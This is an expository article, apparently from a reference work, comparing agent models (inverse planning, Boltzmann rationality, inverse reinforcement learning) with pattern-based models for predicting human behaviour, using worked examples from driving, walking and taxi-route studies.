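# Agent models and pattern-based prediction of human behaviour by AI systems

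## What it means to predict a person as an agent or from patterns

Artificial intelligence systems that deal with people have to predict what those people will do, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb in front of a self-driving car, or which exercise a pupil using a tutoring program will get wrong. Designers can do this in two broad ways. An agent model predicts a person's actions from goals, beliefs and some degree of rationality. For example, if a pedestrian wants to get home and thinks the road is clear, she will probably keep going. A pattern-based model is a formula or neural network fitted to records of behaviour, without assuming that the person has goals. Many working systems combine the two.

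### One merge, predicted twice

Two cars approach a point where their roads merge into one lane. Neither has right of way, and if both hold their speed they will collide. Will the driver on the right let the car on the left go first?

*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) uses data from an experiment that put nine pairs of people in this position in a driving simulator. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer, and could communicate only through the motion of their cars. The experimenters varied the difference in starting speed (0.8 metres per second either way, or none) and the projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither driver changed speed (up to 4 metres either way). Of the 990 trials, 28 ended in a collision.

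For a pattern-based prediction, take the equation that Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, fitted to the other 962 trials. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

log(P / (1 − P)) = −0.30 + 1.11h − 3.30v

Here P is the probability that the left car goes first, h is its projected headway in metres and v is its initial speed advantage in metres per second. If the left car is due to arrive 2 metres ahead at equal speed, the sum is 1.92 and P is about 0.87, so the driver on the right will probably yield. If the left car has a speed advantage of 0.8 metres per second and the same projected headway, P drops to about 0.33. A plausible reason is that a faster car that will arrive only 2 metres ahead must start further back, so the other driver may see herself as being in front, but the equation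 can make the prediction without this explanation.

An agent model starts from a person's reasons for acting. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a study of human-robot interaction, uses one for a related driving task. Its simulated driver scores each plan on forward progress, closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edge, harshness of control and staying on the road, then carries out the plan with the best weighted total. To apply this to the merge with invented numbers, suppose that braking loses the right-hand driver 2 points through lost progress and discomfort, that a collision loses her 20, and that she puts the chance of a collision at 30% if she holds her speed. Holding speed then has an expected loss of 6 points, so the model predicts that she will brake. If she believes that the other driver is about to give way and puts the chance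 at only 5%, the expected loss falls to 1 point and the model predicts, without any new data, that she will hold her speed.

Both calculations yield a policy, the rule that gives a person's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The regression gives the policy directly, although strictly it describes the pair of drivers, since who goes first depends on both. The agent model derives the policy from a reward function, which describes numerically what the person is trying to achieve, and a planner, the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. A driver who weighs every option and a driver who looks only one second ahead may have the same R,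 but they differ in p, which has to contain all of a person's biases and shortcuts.

### Dennett's stances, and what a Martian would miss

The best-known philosophical account of this choice comes from Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later work, he distinguished three "stances" an observer can take to predict a thing. From the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she uses what it is built to do and assumes it works properly, as when she predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but increases the risk of error. For example, people easily predict that someone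 will duck when a brick flies at her, a prediction nobody could make by tracing photons to her eye and signals down her nerves.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a test from information theory to decide whether the intentional stance picks out something real or is only a convenience. By this test, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full listing. His example is a picture of 900 dots, which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the picture is mostly black and white bars, "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is much shorter, so the bars are real even though the picture is noisy. With enough noise, the list of exceptions becomes so long that the description is no shorter than the full listing, and the pattern is gone. On this view, beliefs and desires are real because describing people in terms of them compresses human behaviour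 in the same way.

In "True Believers" (reprinted in part in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*), Dennett responds to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Hypothetical Martians are so good at physics that they can compute every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead, without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling. This suggests that people may be believers only in the eyes of less gifted observers. Dennett thought the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict each finger movement of a broker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but they would overlook a real pattern unless they also saw that other movements, other words or even another broker would have had the same effect on the market.

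This is a good argument against predicting people from particle physics, but a weaker one against pattern-based models, which do not work at the level of particles. A network trained on thousands of orders could learn that the wording of an order does not affect the price. It would then have captured part of Dennett's pattern, even though nobody had built wants or beliefs into it.

A standard reply is that usefulness for prediction does not show that goals are in the head. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists as structures in the brain. Dennett thought this demanded too much, but he conceded that the pattern need not reveal its cause. He printed a second set of dot pictures with much the same bars, made by a program that had no rule for sharp-edged bars. It used loose clusters of dots and repeated majority votes among neighbouring dots. In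 *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich quotes him as holding that what counts as an intentional system is "settled pragmatically", whether or not the thing really has beliefs.

A cleaner example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss in *Agents and Devices*. The network takes a position and outputs a move, and it plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. Yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude more generally that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that one system can in general be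 interpreted as an agent in many different ways. Dennett accepted that this is also true of people, and that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same woman, predict her equally well over the years, and still disagree on crucial cases. This is a problem for an engineer who wants to know what the woman's goals are, but not for one who only wants forecasts.

### A choice between sets of rules

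*Real Patterns* also contains a story about two gamblers. Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he bets on a far more complicated pattern and is wrong perhaps 5% of the time. Both can get rich, and Jones does less work per bet.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives a formal version of this choice. An analyst wants a rule f that takes what she can observe, x, and returns a prediction of some outcome, y. She first fixes a set F of candidate rules, a hypothesis class, and then searches it for the rule with the smallest average error on her n observations:

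f* = the f in F that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures the size of an error. The search settles f, but the analyst has to settle F beforehand. Economists typically choose a small F with built-in structure, for instance every rule on which people maximise expected utility with some degree of risk aversion, which leaves a single number to estimate. Machine learning typically uses a very large F. A neural network with one intermediate layer can, given enough units, approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Agent models are of the economists' sort: every rule in F has the form of a planner applied to a reward function. Pattern-based models usually have the large, flexible F, though the merging regression shows that they can be small too.

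*Agents and Devices* illustrates the difference in size with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An observer who treats the triangle as an agent assumes it has one of four possible goals. If the observer treats it as a device, they assume it follows a table with a move for each of 24 contexts (six kinds of cell it may be facing, times four possible last moves), and there are more than 10¹⁴ such tables. A short walk can be enough to tell the four goals apart, but the observer has to see the triangle in all 24 contexts to fill in the table. If the triangle just follows the walls, however, none of the four goals matches its behaviour no matter how long the observer watches, while the table soon predicts its moves correctly.

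Statisticians call these two weaknesses bias and variance. Bias is the error that comes from F itself, because even its best rule differs from what people do. More data will not remove it. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches people's behaviour, and in practice every agent model of a person is misspecified to some extent. Variance is the error that comes from the particular sample. Other data would have led to another f, and the larger F is, the more the two may differ. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) see this trade-off in contests to predict people's choices between gambles. In 2015 entrants had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later contest with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better.

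Analysts guard against variance by testing f on data that they kept out of the search. This estimates the error on new cases from the same distribution, but not the error under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The merging equation was fitted to speed differences of at most 0.8 metres per second. For a difference of 10, as might occur on a real slip road, and the same 2 metres of headway, it gives the left car about 3 chances in 100 trillion of going first, and nothing in the data supports that confidence. Part of an agent model should still apply on the slip road, since the driver presumably still dislikes collisions and delay. Ho and Griffiths say that under expected utility theory, an analyst who knows how much a person values each outcome can derive a prediction for any new setting. They add that the theory's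 assumption of rationality is false. The analyst can therefore always derive a prediction, but its accuracy is limited by how well the model's planner matches the way the person plans.

### Between the two ends

The difference between agent models and pattern-based prediction is a matter of degree, and research on how drivers merge covers most of the range. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) is at the agent end because it estimates drivers' reward functions from recordings of real forced merges. *Beyond RMSE* (2022), at the pattern end, examines machine-learned models that take in 3 seconds of a vehicle's motion and predict the next 5.

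Process models fall between agent models and pattern-based prediction. They are built from psychological mechanisms such as memory, learning or attention, and need not include goals. In a gap-acceptance model, for example, a driver merges when the gap exceeds her personal minimum. The model includes this decision rule but does not represent what she wants. In a richer model by Siebinga and colleagues, each simulated driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be, and revises the plan when the perceived risk of collision crosses a personal threshold. They present it as a model that does not assume rationality, but the plans optimise comfort and speed, so some agent structure remains. With thresholds fitted to each of the 18 drivers, the model produced 29 collisions in 990 simulated trials, compared with 28 for the humans. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others'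 Minds as Code*, take another intermediate approach. They represent people's routines as short computer programs because, they argue, much daily behaviour follows scripts such as "wait for the green light, then go".

A pattern-based model may be correlational or, if its training data come from interventions, causal. An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. If an analyst fits the merging equation to motorway recordings, cautious drivers may both leave larger gaps and yield more often, so the weight on the gap would mix the effect of the gap with the character of the people who leave it. In the simulator, the experimenters set headway and speed themselves, so the regression estimates what happens when somebody changes those quantities under those conditions, even though it doesn't model the drivers' psychology.

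### Three uses of a model

How much this distinction matters depends on what the model is for. Forecasting means predicting what a person will do if the forecaster doesn't intervene, and a correlation is enough for that as long as it persists. An insurer who wants to know how often drivers yield on a certain slip road doesn't need to know why they do.

A self-driving car that is trying to merge, by contrast, has to predict how its own movement will influence the driver beside it. Recordings in which no car edged over may not show how she will react when one does, so the model has to be right about the effects of interventions. Liang similarly argues that in development economics, a model that identifies the causes of growth lets policymakers bring growth about, whereas one that only predicts which countries will escape poverty does not.

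The third use is to infer what people want, so that a system can help them get it. Accurate prediction is not enough for this. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even perfect knowledge of a person's policy is compatible with any reward function if nothing is assumed about the planner. A regression could forecast the merge correctly every time without showing whether the driver braked out of courtesy or fear, and a car would need that information to give her a better journey.

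## How agent models predict: planning, and planning in reverse

An agent model predicts what a person will do by planning how she could get what she wants. Analysts can also run the calculation backwards to infer from what she did what she probably wanted.

### From a goal to a prediction

Agent models usually describe the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, where each action leads, and its reward or cost. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses a simple one, in which a figure moves around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The state consists of the figure's position, the walls and the objects it might be heading for. The figure can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal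 step √2. Standing still also costs 1, to represent a desire to keep making progress. The costs stop when the figure reaches its goal.

The planner values each action by where it leads in the long run. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward from taking action a in state s and then continuing as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state the action leads to, and V is the value of the best plan from a given state. The planner starts at the goal, where V is 0, and works outwards. V is −1 for a square one straight step away, −2 for a square two straight steps away, and so on until every square has a value. If an action, such as a difficult golf shot, can turn out in several ways, the planner averages V over the possible results.

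A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest Q. Since people don't, most agent models assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, whatever the consequences. As β grows, the probability gathers on the best action, and in the limit she never makes a mistake. In between, small mistakes are common and expensive ones are rare. At β = 1, for example, an action that is 1 unit worse than the best is 37% as likely as the best, and one that is 5 units worse is less than 1% as likely. No value of β is high or low in itself, because only the product of β and Q enters the formula. If an analyst switches from counting costs in seconds to counting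 them in minutes, she has to make β 60 times larger to get the same predictions.

### From actions back to the goal

Suppose a walker comes to a fork in the road, with a café to the left and a bookshop to the right. An observer thinks she is equally likely to be going to either. Whichever she wants, the wrong turn would make her trip 2 units longer. With β = 1, a walker bound for the café has a 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 chance of turning left, and a walker bound for the bookshop has a 0.12 chance.

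She turns left. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the action under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(café | left) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

At a second fork with the same costs, she turns left again. The observer now starts from a probability of 0.88 for the café instead of 0.5, and raises it to 0.98. This is inverse planning, which means inferring goals and beliefs by asking which of them would have produced the observed actions. Each left turn multiplies the odds on the café by e², or about 7.4. A lower β makes the evidence weaker, because a careless walker's turns depend less on where she is going. At β = 0.5, the same two turns would raise the probability only to 0.88.

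The observer predicts her next action by calculating the probability of each action under each goal, then averaging across the goals, weighted by their current probabilities. At a third fork of the same kind, she would turn left with a probability of about 0.87.

Now suppose the two left turns have brought her to the last junction before the café. From there the main street costs 3 units, a lane behind the church costs 5 and the ring road costs 8. If she wants the café, the formula gives the street a probability of 0.88, the lane 0.12 and the ring road less than 0.01. If workmen then close the street, the analyst deletes that action from the map and runs the planner again, and the lane's probability rises to 0.95. Even allowing for the small chance that she wants the bookshop, the probability that she takes the lane is at least 0.93.

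The observer may never have seen anybody use that lane. A record of past turns at the junction would show people walking down the street, but would not by itself favour the lane over the ring road. The agent model bases its prediction on the map and the inferred goal. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) gave an early description of this use of inverse planning, in which an observer who has inferred an agent's goal can predict what the agent will do in a new situation or under changed constraints.

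### Tests on human observers

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum present inverse planning as a formal version of Dennett's intentional stance, and their 2009 experiments test whether people use something like it on each other. In the first, 16 participants watched animations of "aliens" moving through the grid towards one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused partway. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched an alien travel to a goal, in some cases through the same midpoint on every trip, and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

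Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with the predictions of four sets of assumptions about the alien. The table gives each set's average correlation with people's judgements on trials not used for fitting.

| Assumption about the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
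| It may have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but no single row is best on every task. Anyone using the method would have to decide beforehand what kinds of goal to allow, and the right choice differed between tasks.

The bottom row is a shortcut that uses only the latest move, and in the first experiment it did almost as well as the best planning model. The difference came mostly from a few trials in which the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it. The participants seem to have reasoned that an alien heading for goal B would have gone through the gap, so they rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. The shortcut gave the two goals about equal probability. An observer therefore doesn't need a model of planning for much simple movement. Such a model helps when a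 person passes up an option that would have suited one of her possible goals.

In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal did best at β = 0.5, while the one with changeable goals did best at β = 2. The fixed-goal model could account for detours only as carelessness, so its best fit had a low β, which made the alien look careless. A low β may therefore mean either that a person is erratic or that the model lacks a concept needed to explain her behaviour.

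### Adding beliefs

These models assume that the figure knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption in a model called Bayesian theory of mind. Its standard example is a hungry student. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve his campus, which has only two parking spots for them. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it, looks around the corner of a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

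To reproduce this inference, the model gives the student a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks. He updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule based on what is in his line of sight, and plans a route by weighing the appeal of each truck against the effort of walking there. He then chooses his actions by a noisy rule with parameter β. Computer scientists call the underlying structure a partially observable Markov decision process. The observer considers many combinations of initial beliefs and tastes, and gives more weight to those that make the student's actual route more likely.

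In the main test, 16 people rated the beliefs and desires of a figure in 73 such scenes. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model. When they assumed that the figure already knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. When they dropped the assumption that the figure prefers shorter walks, the correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.10. A formula with ten fitted weights on simple motion cues, such as movement towards a truck, reached 0.62 for desires but did about as well as the full model for beliefs, at 0.77. In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out where three food carts stood from the path of somebody who could see them. The full model reached a correlation of 0.91, and the motion-cue formula reached 0.61.

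This is good evidence about how people interpret others, but much weaker evidence about how people act. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, and in the main test they excluded five of the 78 scenes from the analysis because the movements did not fit a rational agent. Baker and colleagues point out that people may credit others with more rationality than they have. In that case, the theory would correctly describe how observers reason but not how the people they watch behave. To test whether planning predicts action, researchers need records of unscripted behaviour.

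### Taxi routes and maximum entropy

Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate a reward function from observed behaviour. For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues put GPS loggers in the cabs of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving. They knew where each trip ended and wanted to learn how drivers trade off features of a route, such as fast roads, small streets and awkward turns.

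They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The reward for a route is a weighted sum θ·f, where f is the list of features and θ the list of weights to be learned. To choose θ, they required the model to use each feature as much as the drivers did. For example, if a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should average the same totals on the same trips. But many models would pass this test, including a silly one that avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that one drives in circles until the totals match. The researchers therefore chose the distribution with maximum entropy, which spreads probability over routes as evenly as the matching condition allows. It has the form

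P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The maximum-entropy model is noisy rationality with β absorbed into θ, applied to whole routes instead of single turns. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. A model that chooses turn by turn splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the two routes that share a turn get 25% each and the other gets 50%, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. To learn the weights, a computer predicts routes with the current θ and compares their feature totals with those of the drivers' routes. It then raises the penalty on features that the predicted routes overuse, lowers it on those they underuse, and repeats the process.

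On 53% of 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route. The figure was 50% for the turn-by-turn version and 43% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning what drivers care about, and only a little from the maximum-entropy form.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same drivers to compare the agent model with Markov models, which are pattern-based and count what drivers did at a junction on earlier trips with the same destination or the same preceding roads. The best Markov model predicted 86.2% of turns correctly. The agent model predicted 91.0%, or 93.2% when it also used the time of day and live traffic reports. The gap was larger for whole routes, where 61% of the agent model's predictions matched the driver's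 route, compared with 30% for the Markov models.

The counting models did badly because they had too few examples. Dividing the map into smaller cells described destinations more exactly, but accuracy on turns fell from 85.8% with one cell to 59.3% with four million, since hardly any earlier trips ended in the same cell. The agent model learns the cost of a type of road from every trip that could have used it, whatever the destination. As with the closed street in the walker's example, if a road becomes congested, its cost goes up and the other routes become more probable, with nothing else to re-estimate.

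The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The 2008 comparison used frequency tables for pattern-based prediction, whereas a modern neural network can also apply what it learns about one road or destination to others. Ziebart and colleagues showed that an agent model predicts better than counting when data are scarce, but they did not show that it beats pattern-based prediction in general.

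### When a bias passes for a preference

Models of noisy rationality treat people's mistakes as random, with the most harmful ones the least frequent. Procrastination doesn't fit this pattern. For example, a student might mean to revise every evening. An hour's work takes 6 units of effort that night and brings 10 units of benefit the next day, a net gain of 4. But if she divides any effort or benefit d days away by 1 + d, the benefit of working tonight counts for only 5, which is less than the effort, so she skips it. Tomorrow's session seems worthwhile, because the effort counts for 3 and the benefit for 3.33, and she sincerely plans to start then. When tomorrow comes, the effort counts for 6 and the benefit for 5 again, so she skips that session too.

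An analyst who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 will calculate that someone who stood to gain 4 units from revising would skip it on fewer than 2% of evenings. After she skips ten evenings in a row, his best explanation by far will be that she doesn't care about revising. He will then predict her evenings very well, but he will be wrong about what she wants and about what she would do if a friend offered to hold her to a timetable.

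Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point about a smoker who wishes he could quit. They build the bias into the planner as hyperbolic discounting, the kind described above, with a strength k that the model estimates for each person. They also distinguish naive planners, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation later, from sophisticated planners, who do. In their example, a naive agent takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop, and eats there instead. A sophisticated agent with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program infers tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together from such paths.

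In one test the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The model that included time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This is only slightly better than even, and it rises if the analyst assumes beforehand that very noisy agents are rare.

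Once the planner can contain biases and false beliefs, the same behaviour has more possible explanations. For example, if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, an agent who went that way may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. Evans and colleagues found that people who see the same paths give much the same range of explanations. But this again tests how observers interpret an invented character, and does not show that real dieters discount in this way. A later section discusses whether any amount of behaviour could settle such questions.

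Choices under risk raise a similar problem. Suppose that a woman pays £2 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning £1,000. The ticket returns £1 on average, so an analyst using expected utility theory would conclude that she likes risk. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, allows another explanation, that people respond to a distorted version of the probabilities. If she treats 1 in 1,000 as though it were 1 in 400, the ticket seems worth £2.50. In Ho and Griffiths' notation, the theories differ in a single term. The value of a gamble is Σ p·u(x) under expected utility theory and Σ π(p)·u(x) under prospect theory, where u(x) is the value of outcome x, p is its probability and π is the distortion. Both theories explain the lottery ticket, but they can predict different responses to an even bet on a coin. She would take the bet if she likes risk, but might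 well refuse it if she only overrates small chances. The analyst now has to estimate π as well as u, which requires choices with many different probabilities.

A simpler precaution is to treat β as a measure of how far to trust the model. The roboticist Anca Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, proposes that a robot should infer β along with the person's goal and "be skeptical of the model" if the person looks too irrational. As β falls, the predictions spread out, and a robot that plans around them has reason to keep its distance. This works when the person's behaviour makes no sense under any goal the robot has considered. It would not catch the mistake about the procrastinating student, because she looks almost perfectly rational under the hypothesis that she doesn't value revision, so β stays high.

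### Missing features and short plans

In the walker's example, the lane behind the church was 2 units longer than the street, and the map recorded nothing else about it. If the lane is unlit and she is afraid of the dark, a probability of 0.95 is far too high. Real routes have many such details. Ziebart and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. When they asked 21 students how they would drive between two familiar places, only six chose the same route in all six situations, which included rush hour and fresh snow.

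Designers can add a missing factor if they can measure it, as Ziebart and colleagues did with the time of day and traffic. For everything else, they gave each stretch of road its own adjustable penalty, which rises if drivers avoid the road for reasons nobody recorded. These penalties are in effect a small pattern-based model inside the agent model, with the usual weaknesses of one. They don't help with a road that nobody in the data had a chance to use. There were also hundreds of thousands of them, enough for the model to memorise the training trips, so the researchers had to discourage large penalties.

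An agent model can also go wrong by planning better than the person it models. The planner in the taxi models weighs whole routes to the destination. A driver who thinks only as far as the next junction may take a fast road that ends in a jam, and a model with full planning will then infer that she doesn't much mind jams. The obvious fix is to limit how far ahead the planner looks. Ho and Griffiths discuss a more general version called resource rationality, the idea that people choose as well as they can given their limited abilities and the effort that thinking takes. But then the analyst has to know how much effort that is. A driver who fails to foresee the jam can also make the same turn as one who doesn't mind it. Warning the driver about the jam and seeing whether she changes course could tell the two apart.

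People may also plan well with a wrong idea of how things work. Dragan gives the example of an operator who steers a machine without knowing how it responds to the controls. The commands look irrational given the true physics but sensible given the physics the operator has in mind. Dragan's method estimates this imagined physics from the commands, works out what movement the operator expected, and issues the command that will produce it. The method first has to learn the imagined physics from tasks where the goal is known, because otherwise an unusual goal could explain a strange command equally well.

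### Planning about other planners

The agents so far have acted in a world that doesn't react to them, but the two drivers in the merging experiment each had to consider what the other would do. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to several agents, to model how an observer infers that one figure is helping or hindering another's attempt to get up a hill or open a box. A helper's goal depends on the other figure's goal, so the planner has to compute the other figure's plan before it can evaluate the helper's.

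Dragan applies the idea to driving. The planner computes how the human driver would best respond to each manoeuvre the robot car could make, and the robot picks the manoeuvre whose expected response suits it. For longer stretches of road, the planner uses the dynamic programming described earlier and treats the human's choices as noisy.

This makes the calculation much bigger. If one car can be in 1,000 states, two cars can be in a million combinations of states, and three in a billion. The reasoning also has no natural end, since the human may be thinking about what the robot expects her to do, so designers have to limit how far it goes. In Dragan's scheme, the human responds to the robot's move as though it were already settled, so the model leaves out a driver who edges forward to make the robot yield.

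### The cost of planning

The amount of computation required has greatly limited where analysts can use agent models, even for one person. Prediction requires one round of planning for each goal under consideration, and inverse planning with beliefs requires one for each combination of goal and belief. Exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, although Baker and colleagues note that approximate solvers can handle problems with millions of states. Inverse reinforcement learning usually requires planning again after every small change to the weights.

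One way to save computation is to avoid planning where people probably don't plan either. For example, Jha and colleagues use short programs to model daily routines. These programs take almost no computation to run, but they contain no goal, so they can't work out a detour when the road is closed. Other options are to train a neural network to imitate the results of inverse planning, as Baker and colleagues suggested in 2017, or to give part of the work to a language model, which a later section covers.

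The largest application takes a third approach, reducing the computation the planner needs. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how a team at Google learned route preferences on a road network with about 200 million states, several hundred times the size of the Pittsburgh map. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. They also combined two older kinds of planner. One is quick but finds only the single best route and handles the noise in real behaviour poorly. The other, the maximum-entropy calculation, weighs all possible routes and is slow. Google's method uses the slow calculation for the first H steps away from the route the traveller took, and the quick planner from there to the destination. At H = 0 it is equivalent to the quick planner, and with no limit on H it is equivalent to the maximum-entropy calculation.

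The team also had a practical reason to learn a reward function instead of a policy. A policy must specify an action at every junction for every possible destination, so its size grows with the square of the network's size. With a reward function, the company can compute and store one number for each stretch of road, and an ordinary route-finding program can use those numbers to plan routes.

The learned model's route matched the driver's exactly on 49.6% of car trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed formula based on travel time and penalties. For motorcycles and other two-wheelers, tested only in selected cities, the relative improvement was about 24%.

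In those cities the team also varied the planner and the reward function separately. With the most flexible reward function, which combined a neural network with a sparse linear model, the quick planner matched 46.8% of car trips, maximum entropy 50.1% and the new method 50.3%. When they kept the new method but replaced the reward function with a simple weighted sum of road features, the share of trips matched fell to 45.5%. Allowing some noise in the planner therefore raised the share by about three percentage points, and the exact treatment of that noise made almost no difference. Using a reward function flexible enough to learn from the data raised it by nearly five points.

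## How pattern-based models learn to predict people

To build a pattern-based model, an analyst needs only records of what people did and what came before it. She doesn't have to draw up a map of costs or a list of possible goals.

### From records to probabilities

For each recorded choice, the model takes in the history up to that moment, such as the options on offer, the person's earlier choices and how they turned out. It returns a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average negative log-likelihood as small as possible:

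L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action the person took at choice t, hₜ is the history before it, and T is the number of choices. If the model gave the actual choice a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Expected loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true frequencies. If 70% of people in some position turn left, the best forecast for left is 0.7. Taking e^(−L) converts an average loss L back into a typical probability, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to about 0.5, no better than tossing a coin between two options.

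The analyst keeps back some data for the final test and often sets aside more to decide when to stop training. What she holds out for the test determines what it measures. If she holds out only some of a person's choices, she tests how well the model predicts people in its training data. Holding out all of a person's choices tests it on new people, and holding out whole experiments tests it on new situations.

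Engineers call the method behaviour cloning when they use the fitted policy to control a machine, so that it drives or plays as the people in the records did. The policy is fitted in the same way as for forecasting, but using it is riskier because the machine has to continue from its own last action, whereas a forecasting model is given the person's real history before every prediction. A small error can put the machine in a position that nobody in the records was in, where its next action is likely to be worse.

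### The walker again, without a map

The simplest pattern-based model is a table of frequencies. Suppose 50 earlier walkers turned left at the first two forks on the way to the café, and 43 of them also turned left at the third. The table gives the next such walker a 0.86 probability of turning left, almost the same as the agent model's 0.87, although nothing in the table represents where she is going.

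Suppose also that 12 of these walkers reached the last junction before the café and all took the main street. Raw frequencies would give the ring road and the lane behind the church a probability of zero, so analysts usually add an imaginary walker to each option. The street then gets 13/15, or 0.87, and the other two get 0.07 each. When workmen close the street, the table still predicts that the walker will take it, because the table doesn't represent closures. The analyst can delete the street and rescale the rest, but the lane and the ring road then get 0.5 each. The agent model gave the lane at least 0.93 because it included route lengths.

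A table also needs a separate row for every history. Ten forks with two branches each make 1,024 histories, most of which the analyst will never see. A recurrent neural network avoids this by summarising the past in a short list of numbers, m, which it updates after each event x:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A final layer turns m into probabilities for the next action. Because the network applies the same f to every event, what it learns from one walker's left turns affects its forecasts for other walkers with similar but not identical histories.

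The network's response to the closed street depends on its training data. If x doesn't include closures, the network will keep predicting that people take the street, as the table does. If x includes them but every street in the records was open, the network can't have learned what a closure does, and its forecast could be almost anything. But if the records cover many towns, with their maps and plenty of closures, the network may learn that people usually take the next-shortest way. It would then predict the detour about as well as a planner, although nobody had programmed it to plan.

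### Learning about goals from simulated agents

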